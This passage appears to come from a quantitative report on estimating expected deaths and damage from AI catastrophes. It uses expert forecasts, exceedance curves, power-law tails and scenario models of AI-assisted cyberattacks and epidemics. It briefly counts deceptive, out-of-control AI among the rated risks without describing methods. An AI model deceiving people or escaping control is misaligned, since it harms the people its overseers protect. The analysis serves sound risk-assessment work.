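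The absence of smaller disasters can provide more evidence, but only with an assumption about the tail. Suppose someone believes that AI disasters with at least a million deaths have a frequency of 1% a year. With a tail index of 1, disasters with at least 10,000 deaths would happen about once a year, and four years without one would have a chance of only 2%, so such a gap would be strong evidence against the 1% estimate. With an index of 0.5, they would happen once in ten years, and the chance of a four-year gap would be 67%. If the curve is flat between the two sizes, because an AI system able to kill 10,000 people would usually go on to kill millions, the chance is 96% and the gap is almost no evidence against the estimate.

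## Expert forecasts at several thresholds

Forecasters can estimate the probability of disasters far larger than any on record. Each estimate, such as the probability that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity, gives one point on an exceedance curve, and a few such points bound the expected harm. The bounds are often wide because most surveys cover only one or two thresholds.

### Two points near the top of the curve

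In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people made forecasts, debated them in teams and revised them over about five months. They included AI experts as well as superforecasters, who had a record of accurate predictions, mainly about near-term political and economic events. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on October 31, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

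The questions included whether AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period and whether it would cause extinction, which included any fall in population to below 5,000. The table shows each group's median answers and the minimum expected deaths consistent with them, for a population of 8 billion.

| Deadline and group | Over 10% die | Extinction | Least expected deaths | Share from extinction |
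|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 87,200 | 9% |
| 2030, AI experts | 0.35% | 0.02% | 4.2 million | 38% |
| 2050, superforecasters | 0.73% | 0.03% | 8 million | 30% |
| 2050, AI experts | 5% | 1.1% | 119 million | 74% |
| 2100, superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 44 million | 68% |
| 2100, AI experts | 12% | 3% | 312 million | 77% |

The superforecasters' answers for 2100 imply at least a 2.13% chance of reaching any death toll up to 800 million, which contributes at least 17 million expected deaths. For tolls between 800 million and 8 billion, the chance is at least 0.38%, which adds at least 27 million. The same calculation for the AI experts gives minimums of 96 million and 216 million. For both groups, most of the minimum total comes from the extinction forecast, which is the harder of the two forecasts to check.

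The upper limits on expected deaths are much less useful. Between 800 million and 8 billion deaths, the superforecasters' answers allow up to 153 million expected deaths and the experts' up to 864 million. Below 800 million deaths, the two answers allow any probability up to 100%, so smaller disasters could add up to 800 million expected deaths.

Much of the debate in the tournament concerned outcomes between the two thresholds. Forecasters who thought extinction very unlikely argued that an AI would have little reason to hunt down people on remote islands or in the Sahara, and that governments would fight back. Others pointed to engineered pathogens, which could spread without anyone tracking down each victim. The argument about remote survivors is a good reason to lower the probability of extinction, but it hardly affects expected deaths. A disaster that left 8 million people alive would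 not count as extinction, but it would kill 99.9% of humanity. If the superforecasters' catastrophes short of extinction killed half of humanity on average, instead of the minimum 10%, their forecasts would imply about 100 million expected deaths instead of 44 million. Asking for the probability that half of humanity dies would have narrowed this range more than asking about the last 5,000 survivors.

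Extinction is also more likely relative to smaller catastrophes in the longer-term forecasts. The superforecasters thought extinction was a hundredth as likely as the death of 10% of humanity for 2030, and about a sixth as likely for 2100. A power law through each pair of points would have a tail index of 2 for 2030 and 0.75 for 2100. The 2100 index is similar to those for wars and epidemics, but two points are too few to establish that the curve between them is a power law.

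The change over time also complicates conversion to yearly risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the tournament's forecasts of biological catastrophes, takes the 77th root of the chance of avoiding an event until 2100 to get the yearly chance of avoiding it. This assumes that the risk is the same every year. The same method converts the superforecasters' 2.13% for AI into 0.028% a year and about 0.2% by 2030. That is 20 times their own forecast for 2030, so they evidently expected the danger to be concentrated in later years.

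Because nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, the organizers rewarded participants for predicting what the others would forecast. In both groups, the best predictors gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of the AI experts put the chance of a 10% catastrophe by 2100 at 3%, compared with 12% for the AI experts as a whole. This is doubtful evidence of accuracy. The superforecasters scored higher overall because they were better at predicting one another, which may reflect how often they talk to each other.

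### From 50 deaths to 800 million

More recent forecasts from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) include a much lower threshold. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced the panel, a group of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make forecasts every month. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the results of the panel's ninth wave, from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%.

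The panel also forecast the chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median forecast was 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 1%, 5% and 10% if it is rapid. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

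If the probability of at least 50 deaths is 62% and the probability of at least 800 million is 1%, the layer of losses between those thresholds contributes at least 8 million and at most 496 million expected deaths. If the probability at the upper threshold is 5% instead, the minimum rises to 40 million and the maximum stays the same.

The top of that range would require nearly every AI disaster that kills 50 people to go on to kill almost 800 million. This is implausible because the forecasters most often expected errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks to cause the smaller event. A power law through the 62% and 1% forecasts gives about 10.6 million expected deaths, close to the minimum. Asking the panel about one more threshold could narrow the range considerably. If it had put the chance of more than 1 million deaths at 5%, for example, the layer would contribute between 8 million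 and 41 million expected deaths.

In their written reasons, some experts expected smaller disasters to serve as warnings and lead governments to impose protective rules before any catastrophe reached 10% of humanity. If they are right, the missing part of the curve falls steeply once disasters are large enough to frighten governments. The argument is weaker for a catastrophe that arrives without a smaller one first, or one that unfolds faster than governments can act.

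The calculation is less exact than it looks because either deaths or financial damage can meet the lower threshold. An attack that did $100 billion in damage and killed nobody would qualify, so the chance of at least 50 deaths is at most 62%. The maximum of 496 million is still valid, but it is even less likely to be close to the true figure.

The 62% is also unconditional, while the 1% and 5% each assume a particular speed of progress. Combining those two into an overall risk requires the probability of each scenario. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert in 2025 gave 23% to rapid progress and 28% to slow progress, which leaves 49% for a moderate scenario. If moderate progress carries a risk between 1% and 5%, the overall risk by 2050 is between 1.9% and 3.9%, and the minimum for the layer is between 15 million and 31 million deaths. These weights are open to question. The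 critical post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* survey objects that respondents had to choose among three scenarios and could not reject them all.

Each figure is the median answer to a separate question. The median expert may differ from one question to the next, so the points may not all lie on any one expert's curve.

The highest threshold in these questions is also 800 million deaths. If the chance of reaching it is 1%, deaths beyond the first 800 million could add anywhere from 0 to 72 million to the expected toll. If the chance is 5%, they could add up to 360 million. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters' forecast for extinction by 2050 was 4% of their forecast for a 10% catastrophe, while AI experts' was 22%. Applying those ratios to the 1% chance gives a minimum addition of 3 million expected deaths using the superforecasters' ratio and 16 million using the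 experts'.

Experts also disagree about which catastrophes to attribute to AI. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert put the risk of a 10% catastrophe by 2100 at 10% from AI and 15% from any cause. Those who gave AI a larger share argued that it is becoming part of every route to disaster, while others considered non-AI risks substantial. Two experts who agree on how likely a war is to kill a billion people could therefore draw different curves for AI.

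One question in the same wave asked experts to forecast, in dollars, the cybercrime losses reported to the FBI. If progress is rapid, the median expert expected these losses to reach $70 billion in 2031, with a one-in-four chance of at least $93 billion. Those two points imply an expected loss of at least $41 billion. They don't put an upper limit on the expected loss, because they don't cap losses in the worst quarter of outcomes. Reported losses rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, which gives a starting point for estimating the lower end of the range.

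### A severity scale with an open top

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the survey of 272 experts, participants divided 100 points among five levels of harm for each AI risk they knew about, over the five years to 2030. They revised their answers over three rounds after seeing the group's responses (the Delphi method). The definitions of the levels covered ten kinds of harm, including these two.

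| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Moderate or severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths or a threat to human existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion |

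This is close to an exceedance curve, because adding the points from the top down gives the probability of reaching each level. But the top level has no upper limit, and a loss of $50 billion falls in a gap between levels 4 and 5. The researchers created the gap when they raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion, after noticing that some risks already cause more than that each year.

The experts gave the highest probability of catastrophe, 21.5%, to AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception, cyberattack and weapons design. That figure assumes companies and governments add no new safeguards. If every such catastrophe killed at least 1 million people, expected deaths would depend on how far above 1 million the tolls went.

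| Assumption about tolls above 1 million | Average toll | Expected deaths over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, tail index 1.5 | 3 million | 640,000 |
| Power law, tail index 1 | 10 million | 2.1 million |
| Power law, tail index 0.5 | 178 million | 38 million |
| Everyone dies | 8 billion | 1.7 billion |

The 95% confidence interval for the 21.5% is 16.9% to 26.4%. Moving from the low end to the high end changes the result by a factor of about 1.6, while changing the tail index from 1.5 to 0.5 changes it by a factor of 60. The other four levels together add at most 785,000 expected deaths, which is the total if every outcome in them killed 1 million people. If catastrophes kill more than about 3.7 million people on average, the open top level therefore accounts for most of the expected deaths, whatever the experts answered about the other levels.

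The calculation also overstates how deadly these catastrophes are. The experts followed an instruction, reproduced by MIT FutureTech, to use the highest level that any kind of harm reached. Global democratic collapse therefore counts as catastrophic even if nobody dies, so the 21.5% is an upper limit on the chance of more than 1 million deaths.

A comparison with LEAP suggests that this matters. The LEAP experts gave a 62% chance to the event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and a one-in-four chance that, if it happens, it will happen by 2031. Together these imply a chance of about 15.5% by 2031. The Delphi experts gave a higher chance, 21.5%, to a catastrophe from a single type of AI risk by 2030, even though their threshold was 1 million deaths instead of 50. The higher threshold could not have the higher probability if the two groups agreed and counted only deaths and dollars.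 The non-lethal harms probably explain part of the difference. Selection may explain more, since many of the Delphi experts put themselves forward and all of them rated only the risks in their own fields. The Delphi figures are also means, which are usually higher than medians for small probabilities.

### Why mean severity is not expected harm

The Delphi study ranks risks by mean severity, the probability-weighted average of severity levels numbered 1 to 5. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives the example of a risk with a 20% chance of negligible harm, 30% of minor, 30% of substantial, 15% of severe and 5% of catastrophic. Multiplying each level number by its probability gives 0.2, 0.6, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.25, which add up to a mean severity of 2.55.

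The mean severity treats each step up the scale as equally large, so it does not measure expected harm. A risk certain to cause substantial harm, which can kill at most 99 people, has a mean severity of 3. A risk with equal chances of negligible and catastrophic harm has the same mean, even though it has a 50% chance of killing over a million people.

The published ranking also gives equal scores to risks with different probabilities of catastrophe. Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics (developers racing to release unsafe systems) tie at 3.49, but the experts gave catastrophe a probability of 21.5% for the first and 16.6% for the second. The scores are equal because the experts put more probability on the middle of the scale for competitive dynamics. If catastrophes average 10 million deaths, the gap of 4.9 percentage points amounts to 490,000 expected deaths.

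Changes in the middle of the scale can't make up for this in deaths. Suppose severe outcomes average 100,000 deaths. Moving one percentage point of probability from catastrophic to severe then removes 99,000 expected deaths, while moving one point from substantial to severe adds about 1,000. Yet the two moves change mean severity by equal amounts in opposite directions.

The effect of safeguards on expected harm also depends on the size of the catastrophes that remain. The experts put the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities at 21.5%, falling to 12% with pragmatic and cost-effective measures. This reduces expected harm by 44% if the average catastrophe stays the same size. If the measures mostly prevent smaller catastrophes, the remaining ones will be larger on average, and the benefit would disappear if that average were 1.8 times as large.

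Adding up the expected harm from all 24 risks could count some deaths twice, because the categories overlap. An AI-designed bioweapon, for example, could fall under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Correlation between the risks would not make the sum wrong, since expected values add up whether or not events are independent.

### Epidemics above a single threshold

Experts have answered detailed questions about AI-enabled epidemics at one threshold. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or 1.5% if large language models could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

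These answers alone imply at least 300 expected deaths a year in the first case and at least 1,500 in the second. A fuller estimate requires assuming an average death toll. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* does this for attacks by individuals, in a scenario where AI raises the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1%. It estimates that this adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

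Applying the same average to the experts' rise from 0.3% to 1.5% gives about 17,000 additional deaths a year. A power-law tail with an index of 1.5 and a cap of 8 billion would give 3,600. An index of 0.71, the value estimated for epidemics before 1945, would give about 106,000.

A single threshold is more useful for comparing safeguards. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. This reduces both the risk and expected deaths by 68%, whatever the average toll, provided the safeguards don't change that toll. A government can therefore use the forecast to help choose between safeguards, even if it can't use it to decide how much to spend on them.

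Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the institute and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a later study by Parry, Williams and colleagues, surveyed 77 forecasters. Their median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%, not closer to the 1.5% that earlier participants had forecast if AI matched the virologists, though the later question also counted outbreaks that cost $1 trillion. The participants were different, so this doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, but it suggests that a conditional forecast may not predict what people will believe once the condition comes true.

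Parry and colleagues also compared forecasts with the result of a laboratory trial in which 153 novices attempted tasks needed to reconstruct a virus. The median forecaster expected 27% of those with access to mid-2025 language models to complete the three core tasks, but only 5.2% did. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell to 0.2%. Forecasters had underestimated AI on the virology test and overestimated how much it would help novices in a laboratory, but neither error is much evidence of how many people an epidemic would kill.

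### Combining experts who disagree

Expected harm is linear in the exceedance curve. If n experts have curves P₁, …, Pₙ, the area under their average curve is the average of the areas under their separate curves:

∫ (1/n) × [P₁(t) + … + Pₙ(t)] dt = (1/n) × (E₁[X] + … + Eₙ[X]).

Averaging experts' probabilities of extinction preserves the average of their estimates of expected deaths, but taking the median or geometric mean may not. Suppose three experts put the probability at 0.01%, 1% and 30%. For 8 billion people, their estimates of expected deaths are 800,000, 80 million and 2.4 billion, which average 827 million. The average probability, 10.3%, also gives 827 million. The median gives 80 million, and the geometric mean (the cube root of the product of the three probabilities) gives about 54 million.

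Estimates of expected harm from a survey depend on whether they use the median or the mean forecast. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives their median as 5% and their mean as 16.2%. If every such outcome killed everyone, which overstates the deaths, the median would imply 400 million expected deaths and the mean 1.3 billion.

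Most of the forecasts above are medians, and individual forecasts can be far from them. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of the forecasters put the outbreak risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter at 1% or more. If the top quarter averaged 5%, the mean would be at least 1.3%, more than four times the median of 0.3%.

Averaging the experts' curves makes sense if one expert is right and nobody knows which, but less clearly so if each expert holds a different piece of the evidence. Many forecasters then prefer the geometric mean of the odds, where the odds are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates argues that simple means mislead when uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude, but grants in the online discussion that there is also a reasonable argument for using them. Bates estimates a 1.6% risk of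 catastrophe from out-of-control AI and considers it more likely than not that the true risk is below 3%.

For expected harm, that argument seems stronger. If there is a 60% chance that the true risk is 1% and a 40% chance that it is 20%, the risk is probably below 3%, but someone deciding how much to spend on prevention should use the average, 8.6%. The geometric mean of the odds estimates what the combined evidence supports, but it should not replace the average over the remaining uncertainty. It also falls to 0% if one participant answers exactly 0%, whatever everyone else believes.

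The mean has the opposite weakness, because a few extreme answers can determine it. If 99 people say 0.01% and one says 50%, the mean is 0.51%, and 98% of it comes from that one person. Dropping that person's answer would mean being certain that it is wrong.

Long discussion does not necessarily resolve disagreements between forecasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, 22 forecasters and experts with opposing views debated AI risk. The median member of the concerned group gave a 32% chance that more than 60% of humans would die within a five-year period before 2100, while the median skeptic gave 1%. Counting only catastrophes above that threshold, the concerned group's median implies at least 1.5 billion expected deaths and the skeptics' median at least 48 million. Someone who gives the skeptics' median nine times as much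 weight as the concerned group's would get a probability of 4.1%, which implies at least 197 million expected deaths, about four times the skeptics' figure.

An organization that publishes forecasts could release each participant's answers at every threshold, with names removed. Readers could then compute the expected harm implied by each participant's answers and choose their own weights for combining the results.

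### Question wording and tiny probabilities

Estimates of small probabilities depend heavily on how the question is worded. In one test with members of the public, reported with the 2022 tournament, the median probability of human extinction was 5% when the question used percentages and 1 in 15 million when it used odds. The two versions also gave different examples, so it is unclear which change mattered more. For 8 billion people, the first answer implies 400 million expected deaths from extinction and the second about 530.

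Experts are probably susceptible to anchoring too. The tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%, and the AI experts' median forecast for extinction by 2100 was 3%. The experts may have found the earlier estimates persuasive, or they may have anchored on them. One participant, who forecast 22%, suspected that others hesitated to go above the highest estimates on the list.

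The institute's staff write in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that people usually treat very unlikely events as impossible, but tend to treat them as much more likely than they are when asked to think about them. A survey of extinction risk has to draw attention to extinction, so it may push estimates upward.

Rounding can greatly distort estimates of expected harm at high thresholds. A person who believes the chance of extinction is 0.1% but answers 1%, because the form seems to require whole numbers, adds 72 million expected deaths to the estimate. The same error at a threshold of 50 deaths adds less than one. Researchers estimating expected harm should therefore word the questions about the largest disasters most carefully. They could ask half the participants for percentages and half for odds, then report how much the two estimates differ.

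### Are the forecasts reliable enough for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not act on such probabilities. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from physics, but extinction caused by AI has no comparable record and no established theory. Estimates of it therefore rest on personal judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that turning that judgment into a number makes speculation look like measurement.

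Some leading forecasting researchers share part of the concern. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, wrote that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and short-term proxies for long-term outcomes are hard to find. Karger and Tetlock still helped run the 2022 tournament, and both co-wrote the LEAP paper with Narayanan and others.

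The tournament's superforecasters put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while its AI experts put it at 3%. Survival alone would provide little evidence about which estimate was better, because both groups considered it very likely. If humanity survives to 2100, that will raise the odds in favor of the superforecasters' estimate by a factor of only 1.03.

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that probabilities are still useful for policy. Hickman, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that they let people see who predicts AI progress accurately and hold forecasters to what they said, and that they can also complement scenario planning and forecasts in words. This is convincing for forecasts that come due within a few years but less so for extinction, because skill at predicting test scores or laws may not carry over to events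 that nobody has observed.

Another reply is that unreliable estimates do not support inaction either. In a comment on the newsletter then called AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary or would make matters worse. Englander agreed that governments should prefer policies that make sense across a range of estimates.

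That seems a reasonable way to use these forecasts. The minimum totals for 2100, 44 million and 312 million expected deaths, differ by a factor of seven, and a precaution worth taking at the lower figure is also worth taking at the higher one. Precautions are harder to justify across the whole range if it includes the answer of 1 in 15 million, but policymakers need a better reason to exclude that answer than the fact that experts gave higher numbers.

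Forecasts would be easier to check if they covered thresholds such as 50, 1,000 and 100,000 deaths, with deadlines a few years away. Events at the lower thresholds may happen often enough to show whether the forecasts are too high or too low. Accuracy at those thresholds would be some reason to trust the same forecasters about a million deaths, but they would still have to explain why the causes of small disasters are a guide to large ones.

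## Scenario-based risk models

Forecasters put a probability on a disaster directly. A scenario-based model divides the disaster into parts that are easier to estimate. For one kind of attack, the expected yearly harm is

E[harm] = N × p × h,

where N is the number of attempts a year, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the average damage per success. If the attack takes several steps, p is the product of their probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps succeeded. Adding up the kinds of attack gives the total.

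Suppose 200 criminal groups each try five times a year to lock a company's files and demand a ransom. Each attempt has a 20% chance of breaking into the network, then a 50% chance of spreading through it, and then a 20% chance of locking the files, so its overall chance of success is 2%. The 1,000 attempts produce 20 successes a year on average. At $2.33 million per success, the expected harm is about $47 million a year.

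AI can raise any of these factors. With 300 groups, eight attempts each and a 4% chance of success, 96 attempts would succeed and expected harm would be 4.8 times as high. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses this formula for cyberattacks and subtracts the harm without AI from the harm with it. In that model, AI adds attacks and makes some of them more likely to succeed. The damage per success stays fixed, which leaves out the possibility that AI lets attackers reach larger targets.

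### SaferAI's model of cyberattacks

The most detailed published model of this kind comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, and its collaborators. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out six steps. Analysts choose scenarios, break each one into factors, and estimate those factors for a world without AI. They then pick tests that indicate how capable an AI system is, ask experts how a system at each level would change each factor, and simulate the total risk.

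*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It measures harm in dollars and takes the steps of each attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of hackers' tactics. It gauges AI capability with Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws from programs that pay people to report them. A typical question is how likely a criminal group would be to write working malware if a given task were the hardest one its AI could do.

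Nine security experts answered such questions for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. Each expert had to estimate ten factors at five levels of capability, about 50 estimates in all, so the team used language models to simulate experts for the other scenarios. A human expert checked the results for implausible values.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems available in October 2025 raised expected harm compared with having no AI. No single factor explained the increase in all seven. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. The ransomware scenario supports this caution, because the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. The resulting increases in total risk sometimes differed by more than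 a factor of ten. If the other eight scenarios have a similar gap, their totals are too low.

### A heavier tail for damage

For the damage per attack, each expert gives a best guess and a lowest and highest plausible value. The model fits a PERT distribution to these answers, a smooth hump between a minimum a and a maximum b with its peak at m. Its mean is

(a + 4m + b)/6.

The maximum therefore counts for only a sixth of the average, and anything above it has a probability of zero.

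In the ransomware example, a minimum of $1 million, a peak at $2 million and a maximum of $5 million give the average of $2.33 million. If the same curve describes the damage from individual attacks, about 19% of them cost more than $3 million. But the layer above $3 million, which counts only the part of each loss beyond that amount, adds only $83,000 to the average. The table keeps the exceedance curve up to $3 million and replaces the rest with a power law.

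| Damage above $3 million | Average per attack | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|
| PERT, at most $5 million | $2.33 million | $47 million |
| Power law, α = 1.5, cap of $10 billion | $3.36 million | $67 million |
| Power law, α = 1, cap of $10 billion | $6.81 million | $136 million |
| Power law, α = 0.65, cap of $10 billion | $28 million | $563 million |
| Power law, α = 0.65, cap of $1 trillion | $138 million | $2.8 billion |

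The rows are the same for four attacks in five, but the last total is 59 times the first. An index of 0.65 is within the range that Chen and Wang's review gives for cyber losses, so it is not an extreme choice.

The proportional effect of AI on expected harm depends less on the tail than the dollar totals do. If AI changes only the number of successful attacks, expected harm rises 4.8-fold in every row. But if AI also opens up larger targets, so that α falls from 1 to 0.65 with the cap at $10 billion, expected harm rises 20-fold, from $136 million to $2.7 billion.

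### What the simulation varies

In each run of the simulation, the computer picks one expert, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions and multiplies the values. The spread of results over thousands of runs shows how unsure the experts are about the average yearly harm. It is not an exceedance curve, because it doesn't show how much the harm varies from year to year.

Suppose everyone knows that there is a 1% chance each year of a single attack that costs $1 billion. Every run of the model then gives an expected loss of $10 million a year. If this result were read as an exceedance curve, it would mean that losses are exactly $10 million every year. The true curve stays at 1% up to $1 billion. The area under both curves is $10 million, so the expected harm is right, but the first curve gives a $1 billion loss zero probability. Simulating individual attacks within each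 run would produce the true curve, and Murray and colleagues list this as a possible extension.

A bounded distribution can therefore make expected harm too low only if the experts' ranges miss the true average. This can happen when experts think of familiar attacks. Someone who has seen many losses between $1 million and $5 million may give that range for the average, even if rare large attacks raise the true average to $28 million. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates total risk when losses have a fat tail, and they recommend modeling tail risks separately.

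Using human experts' estimates for ransomware, Murray and colleagues found that the mean of the simulated totals was above their 75th percentile, so the expected harm depends heavily on a minority of pessimistic runs.

Multiplying averages can also mislead when the factors are correlated. Suppose a year is equally likely to bring 100 attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, or 1,900 attempts, each with a 3% chance. Multiplying the average number of attempts (1,000) by the average chance of success (2%) gives 20 successes, but the expected number is 29, the average of 1 and 57. More criminals may well try an attack when it works more often, and Murray and colleagues do not model that link. Drawing all the factors from one expert at a time preserves part of it, because an expert who expects more attackers may also expect them to succeed more often.

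### Stories and underwriters

SaferAI's scenarios mostly resemble attacks that have already happened. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a way to include disasters that have not. They start from a standard insurance model, the compound Poisson process, in which events strike at random at a steady average rate and each causes a random loss. The total loss up to time t is

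X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t),

where N(t) is the number of events so far and each Z is the loss from one of them. If there are λ events a year on average and the mean loss is ξ, the expected loss is λ × ξ a year.

Carpenter and colleagues sort events into those people have observed, those people have only imagined, and those nobody has imagined yet. They call the last group *solus Deus scit* ("God alone knows"). Loss records cover only observed events. Writing a scenario for an unimagined event moves it into the imagined group, where someone can estimate its λ and ξ.

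In the proposed procedure, an agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, and a separate group of underwriters, who price risks for insurers, estimates how likely it is and how much it would cost. The agency adds the expected loss from the story to the expected loss from observed events, publishes both figures and starts another story. If observed events cost $200 million a year and the new story has a yearly chance of 1 in 500 and a loss of $100 billion, the total expected loss doubles to $400 million a year. If an analyst starts with only the record of observed events and has a 30% chance of thinking of the story, the analyst's estimate will be $140 million too low on average.

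This comparison assumes that the underwriters are right on average. Carpenter and colleagues allow for random errors in the loss estimates, but those errors cancel out. With no real event to check against, underwriters who read the same story and use similar models could all be wrong in the same direction.

Separating the scenario writers from the underwriters is meant to reduce the error of judging a story more probable because it is vivid and detailed. People who did not write the story may find it easier to doubt. For the most harmful scenarios, the underwriters' skepticism has to be strong to matter. A catastrophe ten times as harmful as another contributes less expected harm only if they consider it less than a tenth as likely.

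US law already requires insurers in the federal terrorism insurance program to estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks, which is the precedent for modeling AI catastrophes through scenarios. In one exercise, a car bomb spreads radioactive cesium across part of Atlanta. The scenario specifies the street corner, the amount of explosive, the wind and the contaminated area, and each insurer estimates its losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers.

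The request quoted by Carpenter and colleagues covers the losses from the attack but not its probability. The responses therefore give the event's position on the horizontal axis of an exceedance curve, but not the height of the curve at that point. Carpenter and colleagues' own proposal requires both, and the probability is harder to estimate. The insurers also report only what their policies would pay, which omits uninsured damage, and the request allows them to count only medical expenses for the workers.

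*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) calls on the federal government to run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Even without probabilities, the answers could be useful because they would show whether insurers' estimates for one fully specified AI disaster differ by a factor of two or a hundred. Asking about "catastrophe" in general would not reveal this.

### Tails that the mathematics excludes

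Carpenter and colleagues say they assume only that the loss per event, Z, has a finite average and that a moment-generating function yields its moments (the averages of Z, Z² and so on). That function, E[e^(sZ)], exists in the usual sense only if it is finite for some s above zero. Since e^(sZ) grows exponentially with Z, the tail of the loss distribution must shrink at least as fast as some exponential. The second assumption therefore excludes every heavy-tailed distribution, including many with a finite mean.

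| Loss per event | Finite mean | Finite variance | Moment-generating function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lognormal | Yes | Yes | No |
| Power law, α = 2.5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Power law, α = 1.5 | Yes | No | No |
| Power law, α = 0.65 | No | No | No |

Some of the results hold under a weaker assumption. The formula for how much an analyst misses by ignoring imagined events requires only a finite mean, so it holds in the first four rows. The formulas for the uncertainty of the estimate, which help decide when to stop writing stories, also require a finite variance. Carpenter and colleagues remark that processes of this general type can handle distributions with "massive extrema". This is true of the wider class, but their own proofs do not cover such distributions.

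A cap on losses would make every quantity in the table finite. The problem is also smaller for a finite list of scenarios, each with its own loss estimate, because the average over such a list is always finite. The problem returns when an analyst uses the list to represent a whole category, such as all AI-assisted attacks on power grids, most of which nobody has described.

The Poisson process also assumes that one event does not make the next more likely, but real attacks may come in clusters, for instance after hackers discover a new flaw. Clustering makes very bad years more common. It does not change the expected loss if λ is the correct long-run average rate and the size of each loss does not depend on the clustering.

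### Missing scenarios

Any list of scenarios leaves something out. If L is the harm from the listed scenarios and U the harm from all the others, the total is L + U. Since U cannot be negative,

P(L + U > t) ≥ P(L > t)

at every threshold t. The exceedance curve from the list is therefore a lower bound on the true curve, provided that the estimates for the listed scenarios are not themselves too high. The area under it is a lower bound on expected harm.

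The gap between the bound and the true expected harm depends more on the size of the missing scenarios than on their number. Suppose the listed attacks have an expected cost of $1 billion a year. One missing scenario with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 and a loss of $10 trillion would add $10 billion a year. The list would account for less than a tenth of the expected harm, even though it included nearly everything likely to happen in the next decade.

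SaferAI's method can lead to this kind of omission. Murray and colleagues suggest categories of attacker, target and technique that allow 560 combinations, which they narrow partly by favoring attacks that have been common in the past. They acknowledge this bias and mention that AI agents could attack self-driving cars with AI-written worms. They think such novel scenarios are probably a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That may be true of the number of attacks, but the claim is less well supported for expected harm.

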